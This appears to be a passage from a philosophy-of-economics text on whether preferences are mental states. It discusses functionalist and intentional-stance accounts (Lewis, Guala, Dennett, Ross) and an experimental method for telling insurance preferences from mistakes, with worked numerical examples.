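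Watching Joan bet before and after she learns something doesn't break the tie, even though belief is supposed to respond to evidence. Suppose she sees the barometer fall, and knows that this is three times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. If she began with a probability of 1/2 for rain and values the ride equally in either weather, the odds of rain go from 1:1 to 3:1 and her probability rises to 3/4. The rain voucher is then worth three times as much to her as the dry one. If she instead began with 1/3 and values the ride twice as much in the rain, the odds go from 1:2 to 3:2 and her probability rises to 3/5. Because she values the ride more in the rain, the rain voucher is again worth three times as much as the dry one.

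We could decide between the two explanations with a principle about what Joan's belief should be, given her evidence, as well as how it should change. In Clarke's example, if Eve learns that a shuffled deck has produced a diamond n times out of m, and m is large, her probability for a diamond will be roughly n/m. So if all Joan knows is that it rained on 30 of the last 90 days like tomorrow, the one-third explanation fits and the even-chance explanation does not. Sentence 1 of the small theory is too weak to give this result because it requires only that evidence raise belief. The stronger principle also relies on Joan trusting the records, and trust is another state with its own role.

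Joan's surprise would also help, because it depends on what she believes and not on what she wants. If she thinks rain has a probability of 1/3, it should surprise her more than dry weather would, even when she holds no voucher. Someone could also ask her how likely she thinks rain is. Her answer would be useful evidence, though she may be bad at putting numbers on her beliefs.

Joan's choices can help too. If both vouchers pay out next month instead, tomorrow's weather will presumably make no difference to how much she wants a taxi. She should then still be indifferent if she gives rain a probability of 1/2, but should now prefer the dry voucher if she gives it 1/3. A sceptic could reply that rain tomorrow doubles the value to Joan of a ride next month. No bet rules that out, but it would be a strange thing to care about, and nothing else she does supports it.

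Each of these tests uses a part of the role that bets on the weather leave out. Such tests are less useful where there is no risk and an agent's choices are perfectly consistent, as in the café. Dietrich and List accept that what preferences are, beyond choices, is then mainly a metaphysical question.

### The occupant, the indication and the implicit definition

For Lewis, a preference is whatever state occupies the role. In Joan, that is presumably a state of her brain, while in a Martian it could be something else. The state that occupies the role is close to what Guala calls the causal basis. Lewis and Guala would describe the same facts about Joan, but Lewis uses "preference" for the state inside her that produces her choices, whereas Guala uses it for her disposition to make them.

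Lewis also thought that common sense supplied most of the theory. Dietrich and List quote his description of decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Clarke objects that nobody knows exactly which causes and effects common sense requires. For example, some plausible accounts of belief require sensitivity to experts and others do not, so they disagree about whether a state that no testimony from medical experts would affect can be a belief that a vaccine causes autism. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to take the definition from ordinary usage, but less serious for an economist, who can write down the theory she means to use.

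Dietrich and List require less of the role than Lewis does. They argue that our best theories of economic decision-making all contain something that plays the part of preferences or beliefs, and could not be true without it. In any normal science, we treat what our best theories require as real, at least provisionally, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories, which is why physicists believe in electrons. Dietrich and List consider economics a normal science, so they conclude that economists should treat preferences as real too.

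This supports their claim that preferences are real. To argue that preferences are also mental, they add that filling the role of a preference indicates a mental state, even if it does not constitute one. Guala reports that they are cautious mainly because mental states may have features that we can discover only from the first-person point of view. On this view, if a committee fills the role, that is a reason to think it has a mental state, but other evidence could outweigh it. List has defended a stronger view of groups with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

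Moscati objects that this makes whatever decision theorists postulate "real by fiat". That is too harsh, since the argument covers only what the best theories cannot do without, and its conclusion is provisional. His other objection is stronger. Some respectable theories, in a tradition that began with the economist Herbert Simon, explain choices by simple rules and contain no preferences at all. If Joan always takes whichever voucher the person ahead of her took, she may have nothing that fills the place of Y. Whether people have preferences would then depend on which theory turns out to be best, which is still in dispute. Dietrich and List can accept this, because they treat the choice of theory as an empirical question and mention Simon's as a contender, but it makes their conclusion more conditional than it first appears.

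Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that the theory's axioms and the ways economists use it define "preference" implicitly, so economists don't need an explicit definition of the kind Hausman offers. He considers Hausman's total comparative evaluations a useful model of the theory. The implicit definition depends heavily on use, because "at least as tall as" is also complete and transitive, and those two axioms alone can't distinguish preference from height. Lewis would agree that the theory fixes the meaning, but would then ask what occupies the role.

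Hausman replies that the axioms define a model of choice, not preference itself, since people's preferences can violate any of them. He concedes that important post-war economists treated preferences as primitive and refused to explain where they came from. But he does not defer to them, because he thinks their own practice required them to treat preferences as subjective. He also sees a practical reason for an explicit account, which is that it lets economists explain more about people's choices. If preferences rank only the things people choose between, economists can explain Joan's choice of a voucher only by saying she preferred it. To say more, they have to derive her ranking of vouchers from her ranking of rides in different weather and her beliefs about rain.

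Hausman is right that economists need this structure, but sentence 3 of the small theory already includes it without using the phrase "subjective total comparative evaluation". His reply is therefore a good reason to spell out how a theory uses preferences, but a weaker reason to think that an explicit definition must come from outside the theory.

### Is the argument about psychology a misunderstanding?

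Guala finds the functionalist solution suspiciously simple. If a preference is mental merely because it motivates action, economists have been talking about mental states all along without knowing it, and their long dispute over psychology was a trivial misunderstanding. He thinks this misses what they disagreed about, which redefining "mental" does not settle. The economist Matthew Rabin, for example, wants assumptions to be "as psychologically realistic as possible", while his opponents want to keep the theory of choice separate from human psychology.

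Guala adds that functionalism began with the opposite aim to Rabin's. Early functionalists, inspired by artificial intelligence, hoped to understand the mind as a kind of software, without knowing how the brain works, whereas behavioural economists want to know the mechanisms behind people's choices. Guala also thinks that if functionalists attribute mental states to committees and robots, they need a science of the mental that explains the preferences of people, committees and robots alike, and he doubts that any single theory will.

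Beck and Grayot (2021), in *New functionalism and the social and behavioral sciences*, provide the basis for an answer by adopting Guala's own distinction between explaining preferences and explaining with them. Suppose two rival cafés face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to cut prices. Each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as follows: it alone cuts, neither cuts, both cut, only the other cuts. Cutting is better for each café whatever the other does, so both cut, though both would prefer that neither had. This explanation is the same whether a café's owner decides by instinct or its board takes a vote. Describing the owner's brain or the board's procedures would explain why each café has this ranking, but would not help explain why two cafés with these rankings both cut their prices.

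On this answer, the theory that uses preferences to explain behaviour also unifies them, so no further science needs to cover all their causes. Beck and Grayot developed the argument in response to the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who argues that a term like "preference" is either a sketch of a mechanism, which scientists should eventually fill in, or a distortion of it, which will lead to false predictions when something changes. Beck and Grayot reply that it depends on what the model is for. An economist can treat Tony's three refusals of pepperoni as one preference for many purposes, but not for predicting what he will do once the restaurant changes its supplier.

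This is a good answer to the demand for a single science, but it doesn't show that preferences are mental. Beck and Grayot count Guala's dispositions as functional states too, and even suggest that behaviourists identify choices by their function. Beck and Grayot are defending the idea that economists may identify preferences by their function, which Guala already accepts.

Clarke shows more clearly what a real disagreement would look like. Economists might care only about how Eve's utilities and probabilities affect her choices as her options change. Or they might also care about how information and company affect those utilities and probabilities, or about her emotions. If her disappointment matters in itself, her report that she wasn't very disappointed is directly relevant. If it doesn't, an economist who wants to use the report has to argue that it helps predict something else, such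 as her next choice.

But Clarke also thinks that functionalists face a dilemma. A functionalist might claim that various circumstances give Eve certain utilities and probabilities, and that these produce her choices. But someone could group the physical states that those circumstances would produce in her, and label the groups "utility 100", "utility 80" and so on, in whatever way makes the claim true. We would then learn from the claim only which circumstances lead to which choices, so functionalism would collapse into a view about inputs and outputs.

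To prevent this, functionalists have to explain why some groups of states are genuine quantities and others are arbitrary collections. They might require each utility to be located in one region of the brain, but they wanted to avoid risky claims about the brain. A milder requirement is that a genuine quantity could have had a different value. Clarke thinks even this commits them to the implausible claim that some intervention could give a shopper any ranking whatever, such as one that puts 100 apples first, then 2, 3, 0 and 1, and 99 last. This objection is easier to answer than the threat of collapse. It seems to ask too much of functionalists, who can hold that Eve's utilities could have been different without holding that they could have taken any values at all.

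Guala's dispute with Dietrich and List over committees is largely verbal. Both sides accept that a committee can have a ranking that explains its choices and can be described without describing anyone's brain. If they agreed never to call the ranking mental, they would still make the same predictions about whom the committee will appoint. A change of vocabulary would not settle Rabin's disagreement with his opponents, which is about whether psychological research will improve economists' predictions. Nor would it settle Clarke's question about which causes and effects matter, or the question of whether a preference requires conscious experience.

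### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation as well as a person can. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, even though it behaves as an intelligent person would.

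A similar machine could choose Joan's vouchers. For every possible set of weather records and every pair of vouchers, its programmers have stored the choice Joan would make and what she would reply if asked how likely rain was. The machine looks up these answers, so it responds to evidence, chooses and reports as she does.

Block aimed his example at the view that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence, and functionalists can reply that they require more than behaviour. In the small theory, one quantity responds to evidence, another responds to enjoyment, and the agent's choice depends on both, whereas the machine never combines the two. But Clarke's problem returns, because someone could group the entries at which the machine replies "one in three" and call them a belief. A functionalist could rule this out by requiring an agent to combine belief and preference afresh each time it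 chooses. Tony would then fail the test too the third time he refuses pepperoni, because he does so out of habit. The functionalist would have to add that Tony's habit belongs to someone who can still reconsider when something changes.

Another reply is that the list would be impossibly long. If the records cover thirty days, each wet or dry, there are more than a billion possible sequences, and every extra day doubles the number. Joan needs only the number of wet days, which has just 31 possible values. Nobody could come close to building a list of hour-long conversations. Block can answer that a definition has to be right about possible cases as well as practical ones, which is a fair point against Lewis but has much less force against Dietrich and List. They treat filling the role as an indication of a mental state, and an indication can be reliable even if a machine that nobody could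 build would be an exception.

Guala could accept that the voucher machine has preferences, with the stored list as their causal basis. That seems harmless for predicting which voucher it will take. But its dispositions are narrower than Joan's. If someone offers her a prize that the programmers never thought of, or shows her a thirty-first day of records, she can still choose, while the machine has nothing to look up. An observer who offered only bets from the list would never discover this difference.

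## Neurons, households and countries as economic agents: Don Ross's intentional-stance reading

A functionalist has to look at how the voucher machine works inside to decide whether it has preferences. Dennett asks instead what an observer gains by treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. Applying this idea to economics takes Ross further from the individual person than Guala goes with his committee.

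### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett often used a chess computer as an example. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. In principle this works for anything, but nobody could do the calculation during a game. Someone who takes the design stance relies on how the machine is meant to work. A programmer might know that it looks six moves ahead, adds up the value of the pieces and picks the line with the best total. This is much quicker, but it fails if the machine has a fault.

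Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves while ignoring its circuits and its program. She takes the intentional stance: she assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asks what a rational player would do. If she leaves her queen where the computer can take it for nothing, she expects to lose it. Her prediction could be wrong, but she would make the same one about a computer with a different program, or about a human player.

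The intentional stance can be applied even where it adds nothing. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett imagines predicting that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to be there. The prediction is correct, but everyone already knew that lecterns don't move. The stance does add something in another of the essay's examples, in which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors. Martians with enormous computing power could use physics alone to predict every movement of the broker's fingers and every sound the broker makes. But they would miss the fact that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, by telephone or in writing, with the same effect on the market.

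People's willingness to take the intentional stance toward a system is weak evidence that the stance fits it. Psychologists have used questionnaires to find out whether people prefer mentalistic descriptions of a robot's behaviour. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that these capture only one aspect of the stance, the attribution of mental states. Someone might say that a robot wants a cup without being able to predict anything it does next.

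### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a test for when a description picks out something real. He imagines a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the rows form five black squares with white squares between them. The program then switches the colour of some dots at random. The reprint edited by Bedau and Humphreys has six such pictures, with between 1% and 50% of the dots affected.

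Sending a 900-dot picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. But if a rule correctly describes all but 1% of the dots, the sender can state the rule and list the nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so the exceptions take 90 bits. Even if stating the rule took another 100, the message would be less than a quarter as long as the dot-by-dot version.

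With 10% noise there are 90 exceptions, and listing them this way takes 900 bits, so the sender saves nothing. A more efficient code could convey the same exceptions in about 420 bits. With 25% noise the best code takes about 730 bits. With 50% noise each dot is as likely to be black as white, so no code can shorten the message.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found that description. Whether a pattern exists is therefore objective, though patterns can be stronger or weaker. Six checkerboard images by Tyler Millhouse, which appear on the website Geometry Matters, illustrate this with file sizes. Each image takes up 65 KB uncompressed, but as the noise increases, the compressed size rises from 1 KB to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65 KB.

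The same arithmetic works for preferences. Suppose a café sells ten drinks, which makes 45 pairs, and a customer always picks one drink from each pair. Recording her choices takes 45 bits. Ten drinks can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so 22 bits are enough to specify a ranking. If her choices fit a ranking, it describes them in about half as many bits. Each exception adds about six bits, because the observer has to record which pair it concerns. Three exceptions still leave a small saving, but a fourth removes it.

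If the observer offers her every pair once a week for a year, the full record grows to 2,340 bits, but a ranking that never changes still takes 22 bits. On this view, transitivity and stability matter because they allow a short description. The test is also less strict than the theorem about utility functions, under which a single cycle means that no function fits. An observer using Dennett's test can say that the customer prefers coffee to water and made a mistake on Tuesday.

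*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists complicates Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behaviour. In the café example, nobody could reconstruct the customer's muscle movements from her ranking of drinks, because the observer discarded the movements before starting to count. The compressibility test therefore works only after someone has decided which data matter. Economists usually decide on choices, prices and quantities, but a neuroscientist would select different data.

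### From a utility function to an agent

Ross began to apply real patterns to economics in the 1990s, in reply to the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, who had argued that economics is more like mathematics than an empirical science because economists judge one another's work by purely internal standards. Ross (1995), in *Real Patterns and the Ontological Foundations of Microeconomics*, answered that economics is empirical but that philosophers had been wrong about which objects it studies. Most recently, Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, holds that the intentional stance provides the best defence of the core methodology of mainstream microeconomics, and that philosophers can learn about the stance by watching economists use it. Ross (2025), in *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics*, adds that preferences are attributed to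 agents from outside, not represented inside them, and that students would find revealed preference easier to grasp if economists taught it this way.

Ross gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Economic Agent* (2012). He begins by defining an economic agent as a reference point for ascribing a utility function. A reference point is just an entry in an index that someone draws up for a particular analysis, so a model with three utility functions, labelled i, j and k, has three agents.

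The axioms of completeness and transitivity don't require an agent to have a body, feel sensations or perform calculations. In the work of the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, the agent did have a body, because he ranked goods by the sensations they gave him. Economists later dropped the sensations, but most continued to picture one agent for each human organism. Ross writes this assumption as A ⇔ O, for "agent" and "organism", and treats it as an addition to the theory that needs its own justification.

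Ross doesn't find that justification in economists' work. Most economists measure how demand responds to prices, interest rates and incomes, and never estimate any individual's utility function. Ross also cites Gary Becker's 1962 proof that demand for a good can fall when its price rises even if consumers aren't rational.

A utility function can describe a group's average demand even if it describes none of the group's members. Suppose each of many shoppers has £12, spends a random amount between nothing and £12 on tea, and spends the rest on other things. On average they spend £6 on tea, which buys six packets at £1 each or three at £2. No shopper has a stable ranking, yet their average demand is exactly that of a single agent who maximises the amount of tea multiplied by the amount of everything else, because such an agent always spends half its money on each.

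Ross concludes that economists should drop A ⇔ O. He allows that people can be agents, but rejects the view that they are the standard case and that firms and households are extensions of it. In *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves*, Ross (2006) suggests insects as a better prototype, because one utility function can describe an insect for its whole life.

What the axioms leave out proves little by itself, because the relation "at least as tall as" also satisfies them, so they don't even tie preferences to choice. The argument rests mainly on economists' practice. All three philosophers appeal to that practice, but Ross and Guala agree with each other and disagree with Hausman about what it shows.

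### Do economists mean something different by "choice"?

Many behavioural economists think models of choice will improve as they become more psychologically realistic. Ross replies that this assumes economists and psychologists mean the same thing by "choice". He conjectures that economists mean a pattern in how a population's behaviour changes with incentives. Suppose a tax raises the price of cigarettes and sales fall by 4%. An economist can count this as a change in what smokers choose, even if nobody can identify a smoker who made a deliberate decision.

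In *What is the economic concept of choice?*, Nagatsu and Põder (2019) derived two predictions from this conjecture and tested them with a survey experiment. The results confirmed both, with some qualifications. Nagatsu and Põder explain the results by a weak form of "commonsensible realism", roughly the view that economists study the familiar things of everyday life, such as consumers and prices. This explanation is more modest than Ross's, since he holds that the agents in economic theory are abstractions.

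The experiment helps Ross answer the objection that his reading is foreign to economics. But a survey can only show what people understand by a word. Rabin, who wants realistic psychology in economics, could accept the result and reply that economists would make better predictions if they changed the concept.

### Households, firms and countries

In development economics, the agents are often households, such as Guala's family, which splits its holidays between the mountains and the sea. A firm can also be an agent, even if nobody in it has worked out its strategy. Ross imagines a firm whose strategy is spread across the habits of many branch offices and tends to maximise profits as supply and demand change. No manager or computer need represent the whole strategy, because the firm's environment may keep it in place.

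For countries, Ross uses the "gravity model" of trade. In a simplified form, trade between two countries is

trade = k × (income of the first × income of the second) ÷ distance

so doubling the distance halves the trade. The equation fitted the data for years, but economists did not accept it as part of trade theory until they could derive it from a model of rational behaviour. As Ross tells it, the rational agents in that model are countries, and economists who find the model persuasive don't ask for a further derivation from the choices of people.

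Ross's description of the case is a little generous. The derivation he cites relies on monopolistic competition, and in such models firms normally decide what to produce. This weakens his claim about countries but barely affects his conclusion, because firms aren't people either.

Ross thinks the best argument against his view is that economists break a household or country into its parts when it behaves inconsistently. They explain erratic trade policy by the struggle between producer lobbies and politicians, and they give husbands and wives separate utility functions because treating a couple as one consumer often leads to bad welfare policy. They seem to be searching for the real agents and finding that these are individual people.

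Ross answers that it isn't enough for economists to have a habit of breaking things into parts. They would also have to treat models of individual people as more authoritative than other models that work equally well, and he sees no sign that they do. He could add that economists break people into parts too. Some divide a person into several agents when the person's choices are inconsistent, and others treat groups of neurons as agents, with aims that may be bad for the person they belong to. If breaking something into parts showed that it was never really an agent, people wouldn't be agents either.

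### One person, several agents

In the general equilibrium theory that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu completed in 1954, each participant has a fixed ranking of every possible state of the world, whereas real people's rankings change. If an agent is whatever a given utility function describes, a person whose preferences change is a succession of agents, one for each utility function. Ross thinks in this respect people are more like countries than like insects.

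For Ross, a change in preferences creates a new economic agent, but a change in belief does not. Tony remained the same agent on the night he thought Vesuvio was closed, because his ranking of the restaurants hadn't changed. But if he becomes a vegetarian and starts refusing every pizza with meat, he becomes a different agent, even though he is still the same person.

The number of agents depends on how finely the economist describes the options. Someone who eats soup in winter and salad in summer could be two agents taking turns, or one agent who prefers soup when it's cold and salad when it's hot. The second description is better by Dennett's test because it is shorter and also predicts what she will eat next year. The test is less helpful for Tony, whose change happened once, because "one ranking until March and another afterwards" is about as long as "a single ranking in which the date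 matters". In such cases, the claim that a new agent has appeared looks more like a convention for counting agents than a discovery about Tony.

The rule is still useful because it stops economists from assuming that a person must have had one ranking all along and that every departure from it is an error. It also raises the question of why people are as consistent as they are, which theories of individual choice tend not to address.

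### How a smoker becomes predictable

Addiction is a hard case for anyone who wants one utility function per person. A smoker may pay for a course to help her stop and buy cigarettes on the way home. Ross follows the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who explains such reversals by the way people discount future rewards. Ainslie's formula is

v = A ÷ (1 + kD)

where v is the present value of a reward, A is its value on arrival, D is the delay and k measures impatience.

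Suppose a cigarette is worth 5 to the smoker when she smokes it, and resisting would bring her a benefit worth 10 three days later. Let k be 1 per day. Ten days before the temptation, the cigarette is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and the benefit of resisting is worth 10/14, or 0.71, so she plans to resist. When the cigarette is in front of her, it is worth 5 and the benefit is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so she smokes. Her preference switches two days before the temptation. If she discounted both rewards by a fixed percentage per day, as standard theory assumes, her preference would never switch.

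Ainslie describes this as a contest between two interests. Going to a bar helps the smoker's short-range interest in smoking, while going jogging helps her long-range interest in stopping. Ainslie identifies each interest by its object. The interests aren't parts of her brain, and each lasts only as long as the behaviour it favours remains possible.

In a 2020 interview with Richard Marshall, Ross argued that addictive craving begins with simple repeated actions, such as lighting a cigarette or pressing the button on a slot machine, which produce random fluctuations in dopamine. On his account, the brain's reward system can't learn that the fluctuations are random, so it treats the activity as an easy chance to learn and sends signals that the person feels as craving. Ross concludes that addiction isn't a brain disease, because the system is working as natural selection shaped it. Many addiction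 researchers disagree. He recommends that addicts take the intentional stance towards their own brains and outwit them by finding a personal rule.

Under Ainslie's formula, a rule could help the smoker if she faces the same temptation every day and sees today's choice as settling her choices for some time afterwards. If the rule covers fourteen days, smoking is still worth slightly more to her than resisting, at 16.3 against 16.1. If it covers fifteen, resisting is worth slightly more, even with the cigarette in front of her. But the rule only helps if she believes that breaking it today would mean breaking it on the other days, and she can easily tell herself that today is an exception.

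Ross argues that people expect one another to give an intelligible account of themselves and act consistently with it, because nobody can cooperate with someone wholly unpredictable. They enforce this with smiles, frowns and rolled eyes, which take almost no effort but can hurt a good deal. If the smoker has told her friends that she has quit, a frown reduces the value of the cigarette to her from 5 to 2. That is less than the 2.5 she gets from resisting, so she resists without needing a fifteen-day rule.

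Institutions do the same on a larger scale. Most of Ross's readers will save for retirement, but he expects they would discount the future much as the smoker does in a completely unfamiliar environment. They save partly because overspending damages their credit rating and alarms their mortgage lender. Cigarette taxes and limits on where people can smoke have a similar effect.

On this account, much of the causal basis of a steady preference lies outside the person. That fits Guala's definition of a disposition, which allows causes around a system as well as inside it. It also means that an economist who measures the smoker's preferences when she is with friends should be wary of using them to predict what she will do alone in an airport.

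### Does a thermostat prefer 20 degrees?

Ross wrote in 2006 that anything that pursues consistent goals, even for a short time, can be modelled as an agent for that time. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer, so it seems to prefer 20°C to 18°C. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

Ross requires more of an economic agent than a goal. He says economists care whether an agent responds consistently to changes in relative scarcity, and so to what an option costs. An ordinary thermostat behaves the same way whether gas is cheap or expensive. It resembles Guala's example of a cocaine habit that doesn't respond to cost and falls outside choice theory.

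But a thermostat that does respond is easy to build. Suppose one chooses the temperature T that minimizes (20 − T)² + pT, where p is the price of heating the room by one more degree. The first term measures discomfort and the second cost. The best temperature is 20 − p/2, so the thermostat chooses 19 degrees when p is 2 and 17 when p is 6. It trades comfort against cost, its ranking of temperatures is complete and transitive, and its choices are more consistent than Tony's.

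Dennett's test still gives a reason not to treat this thermostat as an agent. An engineer can describe it completely from the design stance with the rule "set the temperature to 20 − p/2", and the utility function is no shorter and predicts nothing more. But an electricity company may need to forecast demand from a million thermostats by dozens of makers, each with its own software. If the thermostats all trade comfort against cost in roughly the same way, one utility function may replace dozens of technical descriptions. How useful it is to ascribe preferences therefore depends on how many different mechanisms the observer has to cover, which is also why economists ignore how each diner decides.

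Ross counts some very simple systems as agents. Starfish have no brains, yet they pursue prey and flee from predators in what he calls highly rational ways. His view therefore lets some thermostats have preferences, at least for some purposes. This doesn't imply that they have feelings or thoughts, or that they are persons. Ross told Marshall that a robot could become a person only if it discovered patterns by itself, was connected to the world by what it could do there, and was motivated to compare and change its own states under social pressure.

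It is harder to say what the thermostat's preference is about. Dennett points out that the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing in the unit ties its "preference" to warmth. As a system gains more ways to detect and affect its surroundings, fewer interpretations fit, but Dennett sees no point at which it suddenly acquires real beliefs and desires, so his theory provides no sharp line between things with preferences and things without them.

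### Realism, instrumentalism and behaviourism

Dennett calls himself a mild realist, though his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity sounds similar to instrumentalism, the view that preferences are useful fictions. Nobody could find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but it has a definite location, and people can be wrong about it. In the same way, an observer who says that the café customer prefers water to coffee is wrong if no short description of her choices ranks water above coffee.

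Dennett's realism is mild because it allows two interpretations of a person to be equally good. In *Real Patterns*, he accepts that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person, each treating different bits of behaviour as noise, and that no deeper fact need show which of them is right. If both explanations of Joan's bets on the weather also fitted everything else she did, Dennett would say there was nothing more to find out about which was right, whereas Lewis would expect the states of her brain to decide between them.

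Ross agrees with behaviourists that a preference isn't an object to be discovered inside the agent, and the relation between behaviourism and realism about preferences is a theme of his 2025 paper on revealed preference. But he differs from strict behaviourists in two ways. They have to count every choice as a preference, whereas Ross can treat some choices as noise. The intentional stance also ascribes beliefs along with preferences, so Tony's walk to Bella Napoli isn't a problem for it. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, read the beliefs and preferences in models of social norms in the same way.

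A comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post about Dennett on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious worry. People concerned about AI often argue that a system will do harmful things in new situations because it is an agent with the wrong goals. The commenter points out that if "agent" just means "something the intentional stance predicts well", this argument explains very little, because it doesn't tell us why the stance will keep working in new situations.

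A short description of past choices doesn't guarantee anything about future ones. Guala can answer that the causal basis that produced the old choices will also produce the new ones. Ross can give a similar answer, but his causes are often outside the agent. Competition drives out firms that ignore their costs, friends disapprove when a former smoker relapses, and natural selection has removed starfish that approached their predators. This answer works well for firms in a competitive market. But the ascription is then only as reliable as the pressure that maintains the pattern, so an economist who has no idea what maintains it has little reason to expect it to hold in new conditions. To that extent, Ross needs causal bases as much as Guala does, even if he doesn't make them part of what a preference is.

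### Whose welfare?

If economic agents needn't be people, it is unclear why anyone should care whether they get what they prefer. Ross acknowledges this problem, and says that efficiency would hardly matter in general equilibrium theory if the participants weren't at least idealised people. In response, he rejects descriptive individualism, the view that economics is about the choices of individual people, but accepts normative individualism, the view that policy should serve the welfare of particular people.

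Economists have usually judged a policy by whether people get more of what they prefer. On Ross's account, a policy that changes people's preferences also replaces the economic agents, because the agents before and after the change have different utility functions. Neither function can establish whether a person who lived through the change is better off.

Ross falls back on material wealth as his measure of improvement. Suppose a policy gains one group £100 million and costs another £60 million. The winners could compensate the losers in full and still have £40 million. Ross counts this as an improvement because the society is richer, and he expects people to bargain over the gains and then adjust their ideas of fairness to suit the outcome. But if the winners never pay, the losers are £60 million poorer. Even if people later regarded the result as fair, that would be a weak defence of it,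 since people can get used to bad bargains.

The material standard is most convincing where people are very poor. Ross told Marshall that household consumption spending is the best single measure of whether a policy is reducing poverty, provided that it is rising fastest among the poorest. He also said that welfare is much more complicated to measure in wealthy populations. Consumption spending alone would not be enough there, because it also rises when a smoker who wants to quit starts buying a second packet a day. Ross and Glenn Harrison have since developed a statistical version of the intentional stance to measure welfare in such populations, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (Harrison and Ross 2023) applies it to choices involving risk.

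## Buying insurance in a laboratory: telling preferences from mistakes

If every purchase shows what the buyer prefers, nobody can buy the wrong insurance. Harrison and Ng (2016) make this point in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance* against researchers who judge new insurance products in developing countries by how many people buy them. High sales might mean that a product helps its buyers, or that they have misunderstood it. To find out which, an economist needs evidence of the buyers' preferences that doesn't come from the purchases.

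Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, call their solution the "quantitative intentional stance". An observer first estimates a person's preferences and beliefs about risk, using the best models the evidence allows. The observer then works out what someone with those preferences and beliefs should choose, and compares this with the person's actual choice. The observer records a gain for the person if the two match and a loss if they differ.

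### When is insurance worth buying?

Suppose a woman has wealth of 100 and a 1/4 chance of losing 64 of it. Her utility is the square root of her wealth. Without insurance, her expected utility is

3/4 × √100 + 1/4 × √36 = 7.5 + 1.5 = 9

Having 81 for certain would also give her a utility of 9, so her uninsured position is worth 81 to her. Economists call this its certainty equivalent. Full insurance would leave her with 100 minus the premium whatever happened, so it is worth buying at any premium up to 19. Her average loss is 16, so she would pay up to 3 more than that to avoid the risk.

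If she buys at 20, she ends up with 80 instead of a gamble worth 81, so she loses 1. If she declines at 18, she gives up a certain 82 for the same gamble and again loses 1. Harrison and Ng would count both choices as mistakes.

These verdicts depend on the shape of her utility curve. If her utility rose in a straight line with wealth, insurance would be worth 16 to her, and she would be right to decline it at 18. If her utility were the logarithm of her wealth, insurance would be worth about 22.5, and she would be right to buy it at 20.

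### From lotteries to insurance

Harrison and Ng estimated the curve from a separate task, in which each of their 111 subjects made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries with known probabilities. Each subject also made 24 choices about whether to buy full insurance against a possible loss. The probability of the loss stayed the same, while its size and the premium varied.

Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalysed these data with the utility function

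u(w) = w^(1−r) ÷ (1 − r)

where w is wealth and r measures the curvature. An r of 1/2 ranks gambles exactly as the square root does, an r of 0 gives a straight line, and a negative r describes someone who likes risk.

Real people's choices rarely fit any such curve perfectly, so the model also has an error term. In simplified form, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/μ))

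Here d is A's expected utility minus B's, divided by the gap between the utilities of the best and worst prizes. The other parameter, μ, measures how noisy the person's choices are. If μ is 0.1, the woman in the example would buy insurance about 47% of the time at a price of 20, but only about 4% of the time at 40. The model therefore predicts that people make large mistakes much less often than small ones.

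The economist estimates the values of r and μ that best fit a subject's lottery choices, then uses r to score the subject's insurance choices. The score leaves out μ because the economist assumes that noise is not part of what the person wants.

Many economists add a third ingredient, called probability weighting. Suppose the woman knows that her chance of a loss is 1/4 but gives it a weight of 1/3 when she decides. Her uninsured position is then worth only about 75, so insurance is worth about 25 and she gains by buying at 20. She has no false belief about the odds. An economist can treat the extra weight as part of her attitude to risk, or hold that people ought to take probabilities at face value and call the extra weight an error. Economists can't tell from the lottery choices which view is right.

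Harrison and Ng originally assumed that a subject did not weight probabilities unless the lottery choices gave statistically significant evidence of it. The economist Brian Monroe objected that some subjects might be treated as not weighting probabilities only because their choices were too noisy to show it. In Monroe's simulations, the assumption affected the size of the estimated gains and losses more than their direction. Harrison and Ross now recommend allowing for weighting in every subject, unless the analyst has an explicit reason to judge everyone by expected utility.

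Even 80 choices may not be enough to pin down one person's preferences. The original method produced no estimate for 9 of the 111 subjects. Gao and colleagues estimated everyone's preferences by starting from the pattern in the whole group and adjusting it to fit each subject. Most of their estimates were close to the originals, but for 9 of the 80 people they could compare on the fullest model, the two methods gave utility curves that bent in opposite directions. One subject's choices, like Joan's bets on the weather, fitted two quite different explanations, either a curve that strongly favoured risk, offset by extreme pessimism about the odds, or a nearly straight curve with mild pessimism.

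### How many purchases were mistakes?

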